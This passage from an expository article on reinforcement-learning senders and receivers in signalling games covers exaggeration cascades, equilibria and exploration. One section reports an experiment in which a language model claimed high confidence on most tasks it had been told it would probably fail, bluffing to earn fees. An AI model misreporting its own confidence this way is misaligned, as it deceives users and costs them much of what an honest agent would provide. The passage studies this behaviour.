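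An immediate fine avoids both problems, but its frequency matters as well as its average size. If a lie gains the sender 1, a fine of 2 for every lie and a one-in-a-hundred chance of a fine of 200 both make the average reward for lying −1. A sender that is fined every time gets −1 from its first lie and soon stops. Under the rare fine, it has a 37 per cent chance of telling 100 lies without being fined, and until it is fined, its estimate of a lie's reward stays near 1.

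The rare fine may not deter the sender permanently either. Suppose each new reward moves the sender's estimate of what lying earns a tenth of the way towards that reward. The first fine takes the estimate from 1 to −19. The sender now prefers the truth, which earns 0, but still lies about one bad product in 20 to explore. After 29 unpunished lies, which take about 580 bad products, the estimate is back above 0. The sender then lies every time until the next fine, on average about 100 lies later. Smaller adjustments would make the estimate more stable but slow the learning. In the deterrence condition, a high fine can make up for rare detection, but for a learner of this kind it does so only partly, so a designer should prefer frequent small penalties to rare large ones with the same average.

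Whatever the schedule, an imperfect detector can reward undetected lies as well as honesty. Letting other agents impose the penalties adds another risk. Chelărescu reviews systems in which learning agents reward or punish each other directly, and warns that an agent with this power could manipulate others into acting against their own interests.

Repetition can help a receiver even without the threat of punishment. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, the receiver responds only to the current round, and when interests conflict, the sender's learning keeps cycling and never settles. Messages stay highly informative throughout these cycles, and payoffs exceed those of any equilibrium of the one-round game. This is a theoretical result about a particular kind of learner, but it means that informative messages from a learning sender aren't by themselves evidence that punishment is working.

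### A language model with a reputation to lose

Arghal and colleagues also used a language model as the agent. They told it its true chance of success on each task, so that any false report came from the incentives and not from poor self-knowledge. They varied the user's beliefs about the model's honesty and ability, and how much the current fee mattered relative to the next one, across 100 situations. The user was a program that applied Bayes' rule.

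The model claimed high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, and on 98 per cent of those it had been told it would probably complete. Its bluffing rate hardly changed as the weight on the current fee rose towards the level at which, in theory, it should always bluff. The rate then jumped by 12 percentage points in situations where one failure would lose it the user's trust, and by 16 points where its reputation was safe. A strategic agent whose reputation is safe should bluff every time, whatever the weight.

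The model's stated expectations explain much of the difference. When it expected the two reports to pay differently, it chose the one it expected to pay more in 95 per cent of cases. But it put the chance that the user would delegate after a high report at 68 per cent on average, although delegation was certain. When its next fee was guaranteed, it expected to receive less than half of that fee. It bluffed less than theory predicts because it underestimated how well bluffing would pay, so a model that predicted the user's behaviour more accurately might bluff more.

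In another test, on multiple-choice mathematics questions, the model had to estimate its own chances of being right. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 10 percentage points outside the game and 19 inside it. The gap in confidence between its right and wrong answers fell from 0.29 to 0.14, so its reports also became less useful for telling them apart.

Arghal and colleagues then calculated how much users would lose from the bluffing in the first experiment. A user who took the reports at face value would lose 68 per cent of what he could have gained from an honest agent. Knowing the agent's reporting rule would recover less than a third of that loss, because the rest comes from information that the reports no longer contain. The experiment tested how one model responds to a description of rewards and reputation. The model wasn't trained on the game, so the results don't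 show whether repeated loss of trust would have taught it to bluff less.

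## How does a reinforcement-learning sender arrive at its messages?

The sender that Condorelli and Furlan simulate has six possible messages in each of the six states on their grid, so its table has 36 entries. Each entry, Q(θ, m), estimates the reward for sending message m in state θ. After every round the sender revises one entry, the one for the state it saw and the message it sent:

Q(θ, m) ← Q(θ, m) + α[r − Q(θ, m)].

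Here r is the reward the sender has just received, and the *learning rate* α sets how far the estimate moves towards that reward. Condorelli and Furlan use α = 0.1, so each update moves the estimate a tenth of the way. After 23 updates, a reward accounts for less than 1 per cent of the estimate. This update rule is Q-learning with no weight on future rounds.

The sender then chooses its messages by the *softmax* rule, which favours high estimates without always picking the highest:

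P(m | θ) = e^(Q(θ, m)/τ) / Σ e^(Q(θ, k)/τ),

where the sum runs over all six messages k. The number τ, called the temperature, controls exploration. Suppose one message's estimate is 0.04 higher than another's. At a temperature of 0.1, where the simulations start, the sender picks the better message only 1.5 times as often as the other. At 0.01 it picks it 55 times as often. Condorelli and Furlan multiply the temperature by e^(−0.000005) each round, so it takes about 460,000 rounds to fall from 0.1 to 0.01.

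The receiver follows the same two rules. Its table has a row for each of the six messages and a column for each of 11 actions, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. After receiving a message, it picks an action by the softmax rule, then moves the estimate for that message and action a tenth of the way towards its reward, −(a − θ)². It observes the reward but not the state.

The sender and receiver fill in their tables at the same time, so the reward for a message changes whenever the receiver responds to it differently, and the receiver's rewards change whenever the sender uses a message differently. If the receiver were fixed, the sender could try every message in every state and keep the best. Garrido-Merchán notes that a learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem only while the other players' strategies stay fixed. Condorelli and Furlan point out that the usual guarantee of finding the best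 policy therefore doesn't apply. A constant learning rate helps both learners forget outdated behaviour, but it also keeps their estimates fluctuating when rewards vary. As exploration fades, the sender may also keep using a message that is no longer the best, because it has stopped trying the others.

### How one exaggeration leads to the next

Suppose the bias b is 0.2 and the two learners start from truthful play, where the sender reports the state and the receiver takes the matching action. In state 0.4 the sender's reward is highest for an action of 0.6, so reporting the truth earns it −(0.4 − 0.6)² = −0.04. Suppose its estimate for the message "0.6" in that state is also −0.04, so the table does not yet favour exaggeration.

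Eventually the sender tries "0.6" in state 0.4. The receiver responds with 0.6, the sender earns 0, and its estimate for that message rises from −0.04 to −0.036. If the sender is choosing only between these two messages and the temperature is 0.01, it will now send "0.6" about 60 per cent of the time. After ten such trials the estimate is −0.014 and the sender chooses "0.6" 93 per cent of the time. The sender needs no intention to deceive, because the change comes from one estimate in its table rising above another.

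The receiver now hears "0.6" in two equally likely states, 0.4 and 0.6. While the message was always true, the receiver's estimated reward for responding with 0.6 was 0, but that response now earns −0.02 on average. The estimate for responding with 0.5 stays at −0.01, because that response earns −0.01 in both states. After about seven uses of the shared message, the estimate for 0.6 has typically fallen below −0.01, and the receiver switches to 0.5.

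That switch makes the truth less rewarding in state 0.6, where the sender has been truthful so far. The sender's ideal action there is 0.8. Telling the truth used to lead to an action of 0.6, a loss of 0.04, but now leads to 0.5, a loss of 0.09. Sending "0.8" would lead to the ideal action, so the sender gains even more by exaggerating in state 0.6 than it did in state 0.4.

The cascade is easier to follow if each learner switches completely to its best reply before the other moves. Each cell in the table below gives the sender's message in that state, followed by the receiver's best response to it. The receiver's response to an unused message does not change.

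| Round | State 0 | State 0.2 | State 0.4 | State 0.6 | State 0.8 | State 1 | Receiver's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 → 0 | 0.2 → 0.2 | 0.4 → 0.4 | 0.6 → 0.6 | 0.8 → 0.8 | 1 → 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 → 0 | 0.4 → 0.2 | 0.6 → 0.4 | 0.8 → 0.6 | 1 → 0.9 | 1 → 0.9 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.4 → 0 | 0.6 → 0.2 | 0.8 → 0.4 | 1 → 0.8 | 1 → 0.8 | 1 → 0.8 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 0.6 → 0 | 0.8 → 0.2 | 1 → 0.7 | 1 → 0.7 | 1 → 0.7 | 1 → 0.7 | 0.033 |
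| 4 | 0.8 → 0.1 | 0.8 → 0.1 | 1 → 0.7 | 1 → 0.7 | 1 → 0.7 | 1 → 0.7 | 0.037 |

In round 1 the sender adds 0.2 wherever it can, and the receiver learns to subtract it. Little information is lost at first, but the receiver can no longer tell the top two states apart because they share a message. With each further round of exaggeration, more states end up at the top of the scale. In round 3 the sender is indifferent between "0.8" and "1" in state 0.4, but its choice doesn't affect the outcome of round 4.

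By round 4 neither learner can gain by changing its rule. The sender uses only "0.8" and "1", and the receiver learns only whether the state is at most 0.2. Each exaggeration reduced the sender's loss when the sender adopted it, yet its average loss has risen from 0.04 under truthful play to 0.077. The outcome is fragile at exactly this bias because the sender is indifferent between its two messages in state 0.2. If it drifts to "1" in that state, the receiver's best responses become 0 and 0.6, and the learners reach another equilibrium in which the messages convey less information.

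Actual learners change many entries by small amounts at the same time, so their path will be less orderly, though Condorelli and Furlan found that their learners usually ended at or close to an equilibrium. Their learners also don't start from truthful play, because both tables are initially filled with random numbers. The message "0.6" at first has no more to do with the state 0.6 than any other message does, so the messages have to acquire meanings before the sender can exaggerate.

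### How messages acquire meanings

The philosopher David Lewis studied this problem in 1969 with a common-interest game, in which both players earn 1 if the receiver's act fits the state and 0 otherwise. In what Lewis called a *signalling system*, every state has its own signal and the receiver always acts correctly. According to *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal proto-language* (Pawlowitsch, 2006), Lewis was answering critics, including W. V. Quine, who argued that people could not have agreed on a language without already having one. Lewis showed that a language can persist without an agreement, because nobody gains by being the only one to depart from it, but he did not show how a language would get started.

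*Learning to signal*, by Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, models the simplest case, with two equally likely states and two signals. The sender has an urn for each state, starting with one ball for signal A and one for signal B. The receiver has an urn for each signal, starting with one ball for each act. The sender draws a ball from the current state's urn and sends that signal. The receiver then draws a ball from that signal's urn and takes that act. Both put their balls back. If the act fits the state, each adds another ball of the same kind to the urn they drew from. Otherwise, the urns stay the same.

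At the start, the players succeed half the time. Suppose their first success comes when the state is 1, the signal is A and the act is 1. The sender's urn for state 1 now has two A balls and one B, and the receiver's urn for A has two balls for act 1 and one for act 2. Their chance of success in the next round is 51.4 per cent. If they then succeed with signal B in state 2, it rises to 55.6 per cent. By chance, A has become slightly associated with state 1, and further successes tend to strengthen that association.

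Argiento and colleagues proved in 2009 that, with probability 1, these players' success rate approaches 100 per cent, and that each of the two possible languages emerges half the time. Babbling is also an equilibrium of this game, but it is unstable for these learners because once random draws associate a signal even slightly with one state, that association grows on average. Starting with different numbers of balls changes the odds of each language, but the players still learn to communicate perfectly.

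An urn holds the total reward from each choice, whereas the Q-tables above hold a recent average. As the balls accumulate, each new one has less effect, so learning slows down without a temperature schedule. The proof relies on this slowing and on both players always succeeding or failing together, which isn't true of a biased sender and its receiver.

### Languages that get stuck

The guarantee does not hold with more than two states. In *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) studied the same urns with any number of equally likely states and any number of signals. They proved that the expected payoff rises on average and converges, but not always to the maximum. For example, with three states and three signals, the sender can end up using A and B interchangeably for state 1, and C for states 2 and 3. The receiver then always acts correctly in state 1 but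 has to guess between the other two when it receives C, so the players succeed two-thirds of the time.

A third signal could separate states 2 and 3, but neither player can make that change alone. If the sender uses B for state 3, the receiver still interprets it as state 1, and if the receiver interprets B as state 3, it is wrong whenever the sender uses B for state 1. Hu and colleagues proved that the urn learners have a positive probability of ending up with each such language, provided that no group of linked states and signals contains both several states and several signals. Their result doesn't establish how large that probability is.

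Similar traps exist when languages spread through a population. In 1993, Wärneryd had reached a more encouraging conclusion for players who have identical interests and don't know which role they will have. According to his abstract, reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, only meaningful communication is evolutionarily stable. A strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if a small group of newcomers using any other strategy would do worse than the incumbents, and *neutrally stable* if they would do no better.

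Wärneryd also found that signalling systems are the only neutrally stable strategies, but Pawlowitsch points out that this holds only if mixed strategies are ruled out. A population in which some members use A for state 1 and others use B is effectively playing a mixed strategy, so the restriction excludes populations that evolution might produce. She allows mixtures, assuming that all states are equally likely and that no signal lowers the sender's payoff more than another, and finds that languages with some ambiguity can be neutrally stable. The replicator dynamic can therefore become trapped at them. She also shows that a language doesn't last if two signals are both used for the same two states, or if a signal goes unused while there is a state that the receiver never infers.

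Communication can fail to develop even with two states and two signals if one state is more likely than the other. If one state occurs 90 per cent of the time, a receiver who ignores the signal and always picks the act for that state succeeds 90 per cent of the time. *Some dynamics of signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, 2014) reports that the replicator dynamic can then lead to a population in which receivers ignore the signal in this way. Small, steady rates of mutation may change this outcome. If receivers mutate at least as often as senders, almost every starting point leads to perfect signalling, but if they mutate much less often, receivers can go on ignoring the signal. Mutation here plays much the same role as exploration in a Q-table, which suggests that a receiver that stops exploring too early may prevent a language from forming.

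Random variation can also help in small populations. Huttegger and colleagues describe a result by Pawlowitsch for populations of fixed size in which strategies differ only slightly in their effect on survival. In these populations, signalling systems are the only languages that no mutant is more likely to replace than chance would predict. A trapped language may therefore disappear eventually, but the result does not guarantee this for two individual learners.

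### What theorists proved about conflicting interests

Blume, Kim and Sobel asked in 1993 which outcomes are evolutionarily stable when sending a message barely reduces the sender's payoff. Strategies that differ only in how the receiver would respond to unused messages earn the same payoff, so no single strategy can do strictly better than all the others, and their test applies to sets of strategies instead. According to their abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, stable outcomes must exist and be efficient when the sender's and receiver's interests coincide. According to Condorelli and Furlan's summary, if a stable outcome exists for Crawford and Sobel's biased sender, it is the most informative equilibrium. This supports that equilibrium as a prediction, but a stability test shows only what would survive once established, and two learners that start with random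 tables might never reach it.

Suppose the sender and receiver have opposed interests, so that the sender gains exactly when the receiver picks the wrong act. No equilibrium then conveys information, but Wagner showed in 2012 that populations of senders and receivers may never reach an equilibrium. If senders happen to use signal A more often in state 1, receivers who respond to A with act 1 do well and spread. Senders who use A for state 2 then do better, and once they are common, receivers have to change too. Huttegger and colleagues explain that this process can be chaotic in the two-population replicator dynamic, so that the populations neither settle nor repeat themselves exactly. The signals carry varying amounts of information throughout. Wagner's model assumes very large populations and no mutation.

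A small population can communicate honestly most of the time even when honesty is not an equilibrium. Huttegger and colleagues describe a later model by Wagner in which the sender always prefers the "high" act, while the receiver wants to match the state, which is high 40 per cent of the time. Sending a signal does not itself reduce the sender's payoff. In every equilibrium the signals carry no information, and the average payoffs are 0.48 for the sender and 0.6 for the receiver. Honest signals would raise these payoffs to 0.88 and 1, but the sender could then get 1 by always sending the signal for "high".

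Wagner studied a process in which one random member of the population leaves at each step and a newcomer copies someone else, preferring successful strategies. Occasionally, the newcomer tries a random strategy instead. In the long run, the population spends 57 per cent of its time signalling perfectly and only 19 per cent in the uninformative equilibria. Moving from no information to honesty raises the sender's payoff by 0.40, while cheating adds only another 0.12, so honesty replaces uninformative signalling more easily than cheating replaces honesty. The result requires newcomers to try random strategies only rarely, and it weakens as the population grows, because chance then matters less.

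All these models of conflict concern populations rather than individual learners. Huttegger and colleagues wrote in 2014 that, to their knowledge, nothing was known about reinforcement learning in signalling games with conflicting interests. Condorelli and Furlan still describe where two independent learners of the kind they study end up as mathematically intractable, so they use simulations.

Learning agents may also find strategies that a population model leaves out. As *Maynard Smith revisited* points out, the replicator dynamic only changes how common each strategy is within a set the modeller chose in advance. The paper trained reinforcement learners on the begging-chick game and found parents that fed the chick only when it was silent, a strategy earlier studies had often excluded.

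### Learners without a table of rewards

A *policy-gradient* learner doesn't estimate what each message earns. It adjusts the probabilities of its messages directly, making a message more likely after a better reward than usual and less likely after a worse one. In the simplest version, the sender has a preference score h(m) for each message in a given state and applies the softmax rule to those scores. After it sends m and earns r, it changes the scores by

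h(m) ← h(m) + η(r − r̄)(1 − P(m)),

h(k) ← h(k) − η(r − r̄)P(k) for every other message k,

where r̄ is its average reward in that state and η is the size of the step.

This makes the sender slow to adopt messages it rarely sends. Suppose the sender in state 0.4 is choosing between the truth, which earns −0.04, and "0.6", which earns 0. The average push towards exaggeration is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability of sending "0.6", so it is about 13 times as strong when P is 50 per cent as when P is 2 per cent. A Q-learner also has to try "0.6" before it can learn from it, but ten successful trials raise its estimate to −0.014, however rarely it used the message before. At a low temperature, it then switches almost completely to "0.6". A policy-gradient sender that has nearly stopped using a message may take a very long time to discover that the receiver's response to it has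 improved. Designers often add a reward for varied choices, which serves the same purpose as a higher temperature.

Policy-gradient learners also face changing rewards, because the receiver is learning too. The larger difference in practice is that they usually calculate their probabilities with a neural network, in which the same parameters affect every state. A sender that uses a table has to discover separately in each state that exaggeration increases its reward. A network that learns to exaggerate in state 0.4 will probably also exaggerate in state 0.45, even if it has never encountered that state.

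## Do simple learning algorithms reach the predicted equilibria?

Two Q-learners that start with random tables usually reach an equilibrium, often the most informative one. But a similar sender never settles if it is biased and its receiver always has access to the sender's current rule, and in simulations both agents then do better than in any equilibrium. The most likely reason for the difference is that the two receivers respond differently to messages the sender has stopped using.

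### Two learners and six states

Condorelli and Furlan tested their learners at 101 evenly spaced levels of bias from 0 to 0.5, running the six-state game 1,000 times at each level. A run ended once both learners' choice probabilities had stayed almost constant for 10,000 rounds in a row, or after 10 million rounds. In the paper's latest version (October 2024), every run of the basic game ended because the probabilities had settled, typically within a million rounds.

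Learners can stop changing without having reached an equilibrium, so Condorelli and Furlan also calculated how much each learner could gain by switching to its best reply. The gain was practically zero at most levels of bias. It was larger near 0.1, where full revelation stops being an equilibrium, and near 0.3, above which babbling is the only equilibrium. Even there, the average gain was at most about 0.00085, less than a hundredth of the receiver's loss under babbling.

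Between those two biases, the learners ended at either the most or the second most informative equilibrium. The table below shows these equilibria when each message covers a group of neighbouring states. It comes from checking, for each way of grouping the six states, whether the sender could gain by claiming that the state is in another group.

| Bias | Most informative equilibrium | Receiver's loss | Second most informative | Receiver's loss |
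|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.15 | 0 / 0.2 to 0.4 / 0.6 to 1 | 0.017 | 0 to 0.2 / 0.4 to 1 | 0.037 |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 / 0.4 to 1 | 0.037 | 0 / 0.2 to 1 | 0.067 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0 / 0.2 to 1 | 0.067 | babbling | 0.117 |

As the bias rises within one of these ranges, the learners switch from the best equilibrium to the second best while the best one still exists. Condorelli and Furlan suggest that they switch when the sender becomes nearly indifferent between the two. The sender's preference for its own message does weaken in the states at the edge of a group. But with quadratic losses, the average payoff difference between two equilibria is the same at every bias, so the near-indifference can't be in the sender's average payoff.

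In the equilibrium with three groups, the receiver's actions are 0, 0.3 and 0.8. At a bias of 0.11, the sender in state 0 prefers an action of 0.11, and its own message gives it a payoff 0.024 higher than the middle message. At a temperature of 0.01, the softmax rule picks its own message 11 times as often as the middle one. At a bias of 0.14, the advantage is only 0.006 and the ratio falls to 1.8. If the sender shifts to the middle message in state 0, the receiver's response to that message falls from 0.3 towards 0.2. The sender in state 0.4 then prefers the top message, and the learners arrive at the second equilibrium in the table. This account is an inference from the payoffs, and Condorelli and Furlan don't test it.

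At low biases, the learners communicated less than the most informative equilibrium allows. They reached full revelation only when the bias was almost zero, and by a bias of about 0.05 they had dropped to the equilibrium with three groups. People tend to reveal more than the most informative equilibrium allows, so Condorelli and Furlan conclude that these simple learners are a poor model of human play.

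### Varying the learners and the game

The main results held under most of the changes Condorelli and Furlan made. They tried 25 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule, and found that intermediate learning rates were best for reaching equilibrium. Reducing exploration more slowly always helped, and also brought the learners closer to the most informative equilibrium.

Giving the sender nine messages instead of six slowed learning but changed little else, because the sender learned to avoid the redundant ones. With only three messages, the learners tended to settle on the most informative equilibrium that this allowed. Changing the number of actions, or replacing the squared loss with an absolute or fourth-power loss, didn't change the main results either. Play was noisier with nine states than with six. Condorelli and Furlan attribute this to the larger tables, where each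 entry is visited fewer times before exploration fades.

Condorelli and Furlan also varied how likely each state was. When higher states were more likely, the results again resembled the most informative equilibrium. When higher states were less likely, the receiver's payoff was lower than under babbling, and the sender's was higher. They say they have no convincing explanation, but suspect that the receiver sometimes has more than one best action.

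That can't be the whole explanation, because a receiver with two best actions earns the same from either. The receiver can also always ignore the messages and take the babbling action, so in any equilibrium it earns at least the babbling payoff. Unless the benchmark is slightly off, these runs must have ended outside equilibrium, even though Condorelli and Furlan say that their convergence result holds for the other versions of the game. Perhaps exploration faded while some of the receiver's estimates were still wrong. Condorelli and Furlan suggest that communication may favour the sender in games where the two sides prefer different equilibria, but this case only weakly supports that if the receiver was making mistakes.

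### A receiver that knows the sender's rule

*The Algorithmic Advantage*, a February 2026 working paper by Emilio Calvano, Clemens Possnig and Juha Tolvanen, keeps the Q-learning sender but pairs it with a sophisticated receiver, which responds to each message with the average of the states in which the sender currently sends it. The receiver can't tell whether a particular message was an experiment. The motivating example is a rental platform that suggests daily prices to its hosts. A single host is too small to influence what the algorithm learns, but hosts may learn how the algorithm behaves faster than its behavior changes.

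In the simulations, Calvano and colleagues used 21 states, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and 21 messages. The sender followed the softmax rule with a falling temperature, but throughout the simulation it picked a message completely at random once in a thousand rounds.

They first considered a sender with no bias. Suppose it starts by babbling, choosing among the 21 messages at random in every state, so the receiver responds to each with 0.5. If the probability of message A in state 0.1 then doubles by chance, the receiver's best response to A falls to 0.48. In state 0.1, the reward for A rises from −0.16 to −0.146, so the sender uses it more. In state 0.9, the reward for A falls from −0.16 to −0.175, so the sender uses it less. Both changes make A a clearer sign of a low state, which moves the agents further from babbling.

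Full revelation would be best for both parties, but the sender may settle for less. Calvano and colleagues prove that, with enough learning and little remaining exploration, it can settle near an equilibrium only if that equilibrium meets three conditions:

- Each message covers a block of neighbouring states.
- The middle state, 0.5, doesn't share a message with any other. A message that the sender uses only at random tells the receiver nothing, so the receiver responds with 0.5, which is ideal in that state.
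- Neighbouring groups differ in size by at most one state. If one group had two more states than its neighbour, the sender at the boundary would be indifferent between their messages. Any drift towards the smaller group's message would make that message more attractive, and the larger group would lose a state.

On the 21-state grid, the worst rule that meets these conditions gives 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 their own messages. Moving outward on each side, the next two states share a message, then the next three, then the last four. The receiver's average loss is 0.0018, compared with 0.0917 under babbling, so the rule achieves 98 per cent of the possible gain. Calvano and colleagues prove that this minimum approaches 100 per cent as the grid becomes finer. On a five-state grid, the same conditions guarantee only 90 per cent.

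The 98 per cent refers to payoffs, and the messages are less precise than that figure may suggest. The worst rule sorts 21 states into nine groups and has a normalised mutual information of only 0.68, but the states it confuses are close together.

The simulations matched the theory. The sender achieved between 98.0 and 99.5 per cent of the possible gain in 1,000 runs that began with babbling, and between 98.5 and 99.7 per cent in 1,000 runs that began with full revelation. No run ended at full revelation.

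### How exploration rewards exaggeration

An unbiased sender abandons full revelation because its own experiments lead the receiver to discount its messages. Suppose the sender normally reports the exact state but sends a random message 10 per cent of the time. Because a report of "0.1" may be random, the receiver's best response is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14. By the same calculation, its best response to "0.05" is 0.095. In state 0.1, the sender therefore gets closer to its ideal action by reporting 0.05 than by telling the truth.

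As with a biased sender, one exaggeration leads to the next, but here the sender exaggerates downwards in low states and upwards in high ones. States near the ends end up sharing messages, while those near the middle, where caution makes little difference, still have distinct messages.

On this grid, a sender that otherwise tells the truth gains by exaggerating only if it sends random messages more than about 5 per cent of the time. The permanent rate in the simulations is 0.1 per cent, far below that. But the sender explores much more at the start, and the groups it forms during that period remain an equilibrium after exploration declines. Calvano and colleagues found that if the temperature fell very slowly to a very low level, the unbiased sender nearly always escaped these groups and reached full revelation.

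### Why the biased sender never settles

Calvano and colleagues prove that the sender never settles at any equilibrium when its bias is more than half the distance between neighbouring states (0.025 on the 21-state grid). They assume that exploration falls to a low level but never ends.

Unused messages break the equilibria. In the six-state grid with a bias of 0.12, the best equilibrium leads to actions of 0, 0.3 and 0.8. In state 0.4, the sender wants 0.52 but gets 0.3. If the sender uses some message only at random, the receiver responds to that message with 0.5. The sender discovers this by experimenting and starts using the message in state 0.4, which breaks the equilibrium.

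Equilibria that use every message by giving several the same meaning are also unstable. If one of these messages becomes slightly more common in the higher states of its group, the receiver's response to it rises. The sender then finds the message more attractive in those states, and the difference between the messages grows.

The cascade described earlier, with a bias of 0.2, ended at an equilibrium in which the receiver learned only whether the state was at most 0.2. That calculation assumed that the receiver's response to an unused message never changed. Suppose instead that the receiver responds to unused messages with 0.5, and everything else stays the same. The first two rounds are as before, but then the messages begin to rotate. As in the earlier table, each cell gives the sender's message and then the receiver's best response.

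| Round | State 0 | State 0.2 | State 0.4 | States 0.6, 0.8 and 1 | Unused messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 → 0 | 0.6 → 0.2 | 0.8 → 0.4 | 1 → 0.8 | 0 and 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.6 → 0 | 0.8 → 0.2 | 0 → 0.4 | 1 → 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.8 → 0 | 0 → 0.2 | 0.2 → 0.4 | 1 → 0.8 | 0.4 and 0.6 |
| 5 | 0 → 0 | 0.2 → 0.2 | 0.4 → 0.4 | 1 → 0.8 | 0.6 and 0.8 |
| 6 | 0.2 → 0 | 0.4 → 0.2 | 0.6 → 0.4 | 1 → 0.8 | 0 and 0.8 |
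| 7 | 0.4 → 0 | 0.6 → 0.2 | 0.8 → 0.4 | 1 → 0.8 | 0 and 0.2 |

In state 0.4, the sender wants an action of 0.6. After round 2, joining the top group would get it 0.8, but the unused message "0" would get it 0.5, which is closer. It switches to "0" in round 3, and the receiver works out that "0" now means state 0.4 and responds with an action of 0.4. The sender wants that action in state 0.2, so in round 4 it sends "0" in that state too. In state 0.4 it switches to another unused message, and by round 7 it is sending the same messages as in round 2.

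In every round the receiver can tell the three lowest states apart and confuses only the top three. Its average loss is 0.013, compared with 0.037 in the best equilibrium at this bias. The sender's is 0.053, compared with 0.077. The sender always has a reason to change its messages, so this can't be an equilibrium, but the receiver adapts to each change quickly enough that little information is lost.

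Calvano and colleagues found a similar pattern in their simulations on the larger grid. Above a cutoff, states share one or more fixed messages. Below it, the sender keeps imitating higher states, stops using the lowest state's old message, and then reuses it in a state near the middle. They call this pattern an "escalator". Both parties did better than in the best equilibrium at every reported level of bias. The proof shows only that the sender doesn't settle, so the evidence for the higher payoffs comes from the simulations.

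The maximum number of intervals is a limit on equilibria, so a learner that never reaches an equilibrium can exceed it, although Garrido-Merchán describes it as a limit that no architecture can exceed. In the table above, the sender distinguishes four groups of states at a bias where the best equilibrium has only two intervals.

Such a sender would be of little use to a receiver that takes messages literally. In round 3, for example, it sends "0.6" in the lowest state and "0" in state 0.4. Calvano and colleagues also ran versions in which departing from a message's natural meaning carried a small penalty, or in which some receivers took messages literally. The same general patterns appeared, but the sender adopted the natural vocabulary.

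### Why the two studies disagree

Condorelli and Furlan's simulations are consistent with the theorem about biased senders, because their learners don't meet its assumptions. Every run of their basic game satisfied their stopping rule, so none kept cycling.

| | Condorelli and Furlan | *The Algorithmic Advantage* |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver | Q-learner with the same learning rate as the sender | knows the sender's current rule |
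| States in the main simulations | 6 | 21 |
| Exploration | fades towards zero | falls to a low level and continues |
| Response to an unused message | whatever the receiver last learned | 0.5 |
| Result with a biased sender | usually settles at an equilibrium | keeps cycling |

The last difference in design probably matters most. Condorelli and Furlan's receiver revises its response to a message only when it receives that message. As exploration fades, the sender stops sending messages that the equilibrium doesn't use, so the receiver's responses to them stop changing. If the sender wouldn't gain from those responses in any state, the equilibrium survives. The two versions of the cascade show that this difference alone can determine whether play settles or cycles, at least when each side switches fully to its best reply. Neither paper tests this explanation.

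How fast the receiver learns may also matter. Calvano and colleagues extend their results to a receiver that learns, but only if its learning eventually becomes much faster than the sender's. Condorelli and Furlan give both learners the same learning rate, but their receiver probably learns more slowly, because its table has 66 entries while the sender's has 36, and each learner updates one entry per round.

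If the receiver in the table above used each set of responses one round late, its average loss from round 3 on would be 0.028. That is twice its loss when it keeps up, but still less than in the best equilibrium. The sender's loss would fall to 0.035. This calculation covers only a short, regular delay. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a receiver that lags behind the sender would generally learn less, because the sender would keep overcorrecting for responses that had already changed, and that communication might even collapse into babbling.

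A direct test would change one feature at a time. Researchers could keep Condorelli and Furlan's learning receiver but have the sender permanently send a small share of its messages at random. In a second experiment, they could pair a sender that eventually stops exploring with a receiver that knows the sender's rule. If the explanation above is right, permanent exploration should make the first pair less likely to settle.

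### When more exploration helps

Slowing the decay of exploration helped Condorelli and Furlan's learners at all levels of bias, but in *The Algorithmic Advantage* it eventually lowered the biased sender's payoff. In both studies, unbiased senders came closer to full revelation when exploration declined slowly.

When both sides are learning, each needs time to correct its early mistakes before exploration fades. Play is noisier with nine states, which supports this explanation, since larger tables have the same effect as a shorter period of exploration.

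A receiver that already knows the sender's rule has no mistakes to correct, so it gains nothing from a longer learning period. It still responds cautiously while the sender is exploring, so the sender gains by exaggerating. Once exploration has almost ended, a sender with no bias loses its reason to exaggerate and can start sending different messages for states it had grouped together. A biased sender still has a reason to exaggerate, so the groups it formed at the top of the scale may persist, leaving fewer states in the informative cycle. This would explain the lower payoffs, but Calvano and colleagues don't test the explanation.

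"Slow" also means different things in the two studies. In the main simulations of *The Algorithmic Advantage*, the temperature takes about 23,000 rounds to fall by a factor of ten, spread over the 441 entries in the sender's table. Even with the fastest decay that Condorelli and Furlan tried, the same drop takes about 115,000 rounds, spread over 36 entries. Condorelli and Furlan's learners start from less information than the best equilibrium conveys, whereas the cycling sender conveys more. Longer exploration could therefore bring both closer to that equilibrium, from opposite sides. Calvano and colleagues rescale the payoffs in this comparison, so it isn't clear how far the biased sender's payoff falls.

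They suggest that designers who don't know whether their algorithm's interests match the user's may prefer exploration to decline faster than would be ideal for an unbiased sender. The sender would then lose a little accuracy if the interests are aligned, but avoid a larger loss if they aren't.

### Learning a whole reporting rule

The senders in both studies learn the reward for each message in each state. *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) instead simulates a sender that learns the reward for an entire reporting rule. The sender commits to one rule for 50 rounds at a time, and the receiver sees the rule before responding.

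In their first example, a professor recommends students to a recruiter. One student in three is strong. The recruiter gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one, while the professor gains 1 from any hire. The professor would have no more influence than the adviser on commission unless he could commit in advance to a rule for recommending students. His best rule is to recommend every strong student and half of the weak ones. A recommended student is then equally likely to be strong or weak, so the recruiter is just willing to hire, and two-thirds of all students get jobs, compared with one-third if the professor were fully honest.

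The learning professor came close to the ideal rule. It mostly used one of two rules. The first was to recommend every strong student and 45 per cent of the weak ones, which leaves the recruiter a small gain from hiring. The second was to recommend no strong students and 55 per cent of the weak ones. This conveys the same information with the labels reversed, so the recruiter should hire the students the professor doesn't recommend. Over 100 trials, the professor earned an average of 0.54 per student and the recruiter 0.06, compared with 0.67 and 0 under the ideal rule.

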